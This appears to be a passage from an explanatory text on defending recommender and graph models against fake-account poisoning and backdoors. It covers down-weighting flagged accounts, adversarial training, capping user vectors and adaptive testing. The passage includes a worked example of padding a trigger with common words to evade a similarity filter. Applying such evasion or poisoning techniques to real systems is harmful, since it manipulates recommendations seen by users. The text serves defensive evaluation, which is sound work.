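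The platform can reduce these mistakes by giving suspicious accounts less weight in training instead of deleting them. If each of the 585 flagged accounts counted for a tenth of a normal one, the real customers among them would still influence the model, and the fakes would have much less effect.

Robust training limits the influence of bad data without first identifying fake accounts. One version, adversarial training, trains the model on the small changes to its vectors that would harm its rankings most. This makes the rankings less sensitive to small changes, but a group of fake users can cause larger changes than those used in training.

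Another approach limits how much a single account can contribute. In the earlier LightGCN example, a fake user with the vector (10, 0) adds 1 to the lamp's score for Ana. If the platform capped the length of every user's vector at 2, the fake user would add only 0.2. This cap could weaken the SNT-BA backdoor, but in that attack the attacker trains the recommender, so someone else would have to apply the cap in the running system.

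Wang and colleagues found that recommenders trained with contrastive methods can handle random noise well but still be easy to manipulate. Platforms therefore need to test any robust training method against fake users designed to defeat it.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Researchers have little reason to look for defences that defeat their own new attacks, or to strengthen the attacks they use to test their own defences. An adaptive test addresses the second problem by letting the attacker redesign the attack with full knowledge of the defence.

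Small changes might get past the simpler defences. For example, an attacker could hide R from a similarity filter by adding six common words to its 14 rare ones. If a paper with 18 words contains three of those common words, its cosine similarity to R rises from 0 to 0.16, which could be higher than the similarity between many papers that really cite each other. The model could still learn the rare words.

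For a fair test, the experimenter should also tune the defence, but without using information that only the attacker would have, such as which nodes are fake. Running the defended model on clean data would reveal failures like the one that may have affected T-Shield in Pal and colleagues' test.

For a backdoor, the experimenter would also need to run the clean-model control before and after applying the defence. If a trigger succeeds on 84% of pairs in a clean model and 91% in a poisoned one, a defence that lowers the second figure to 84% has removed all the benefit of poisoning, even though the attack success rate is still high. To lower it further, the defender has to make the clean model less susceptible to the trigger, and the experimenter should then report how many real links the model no longer finds.
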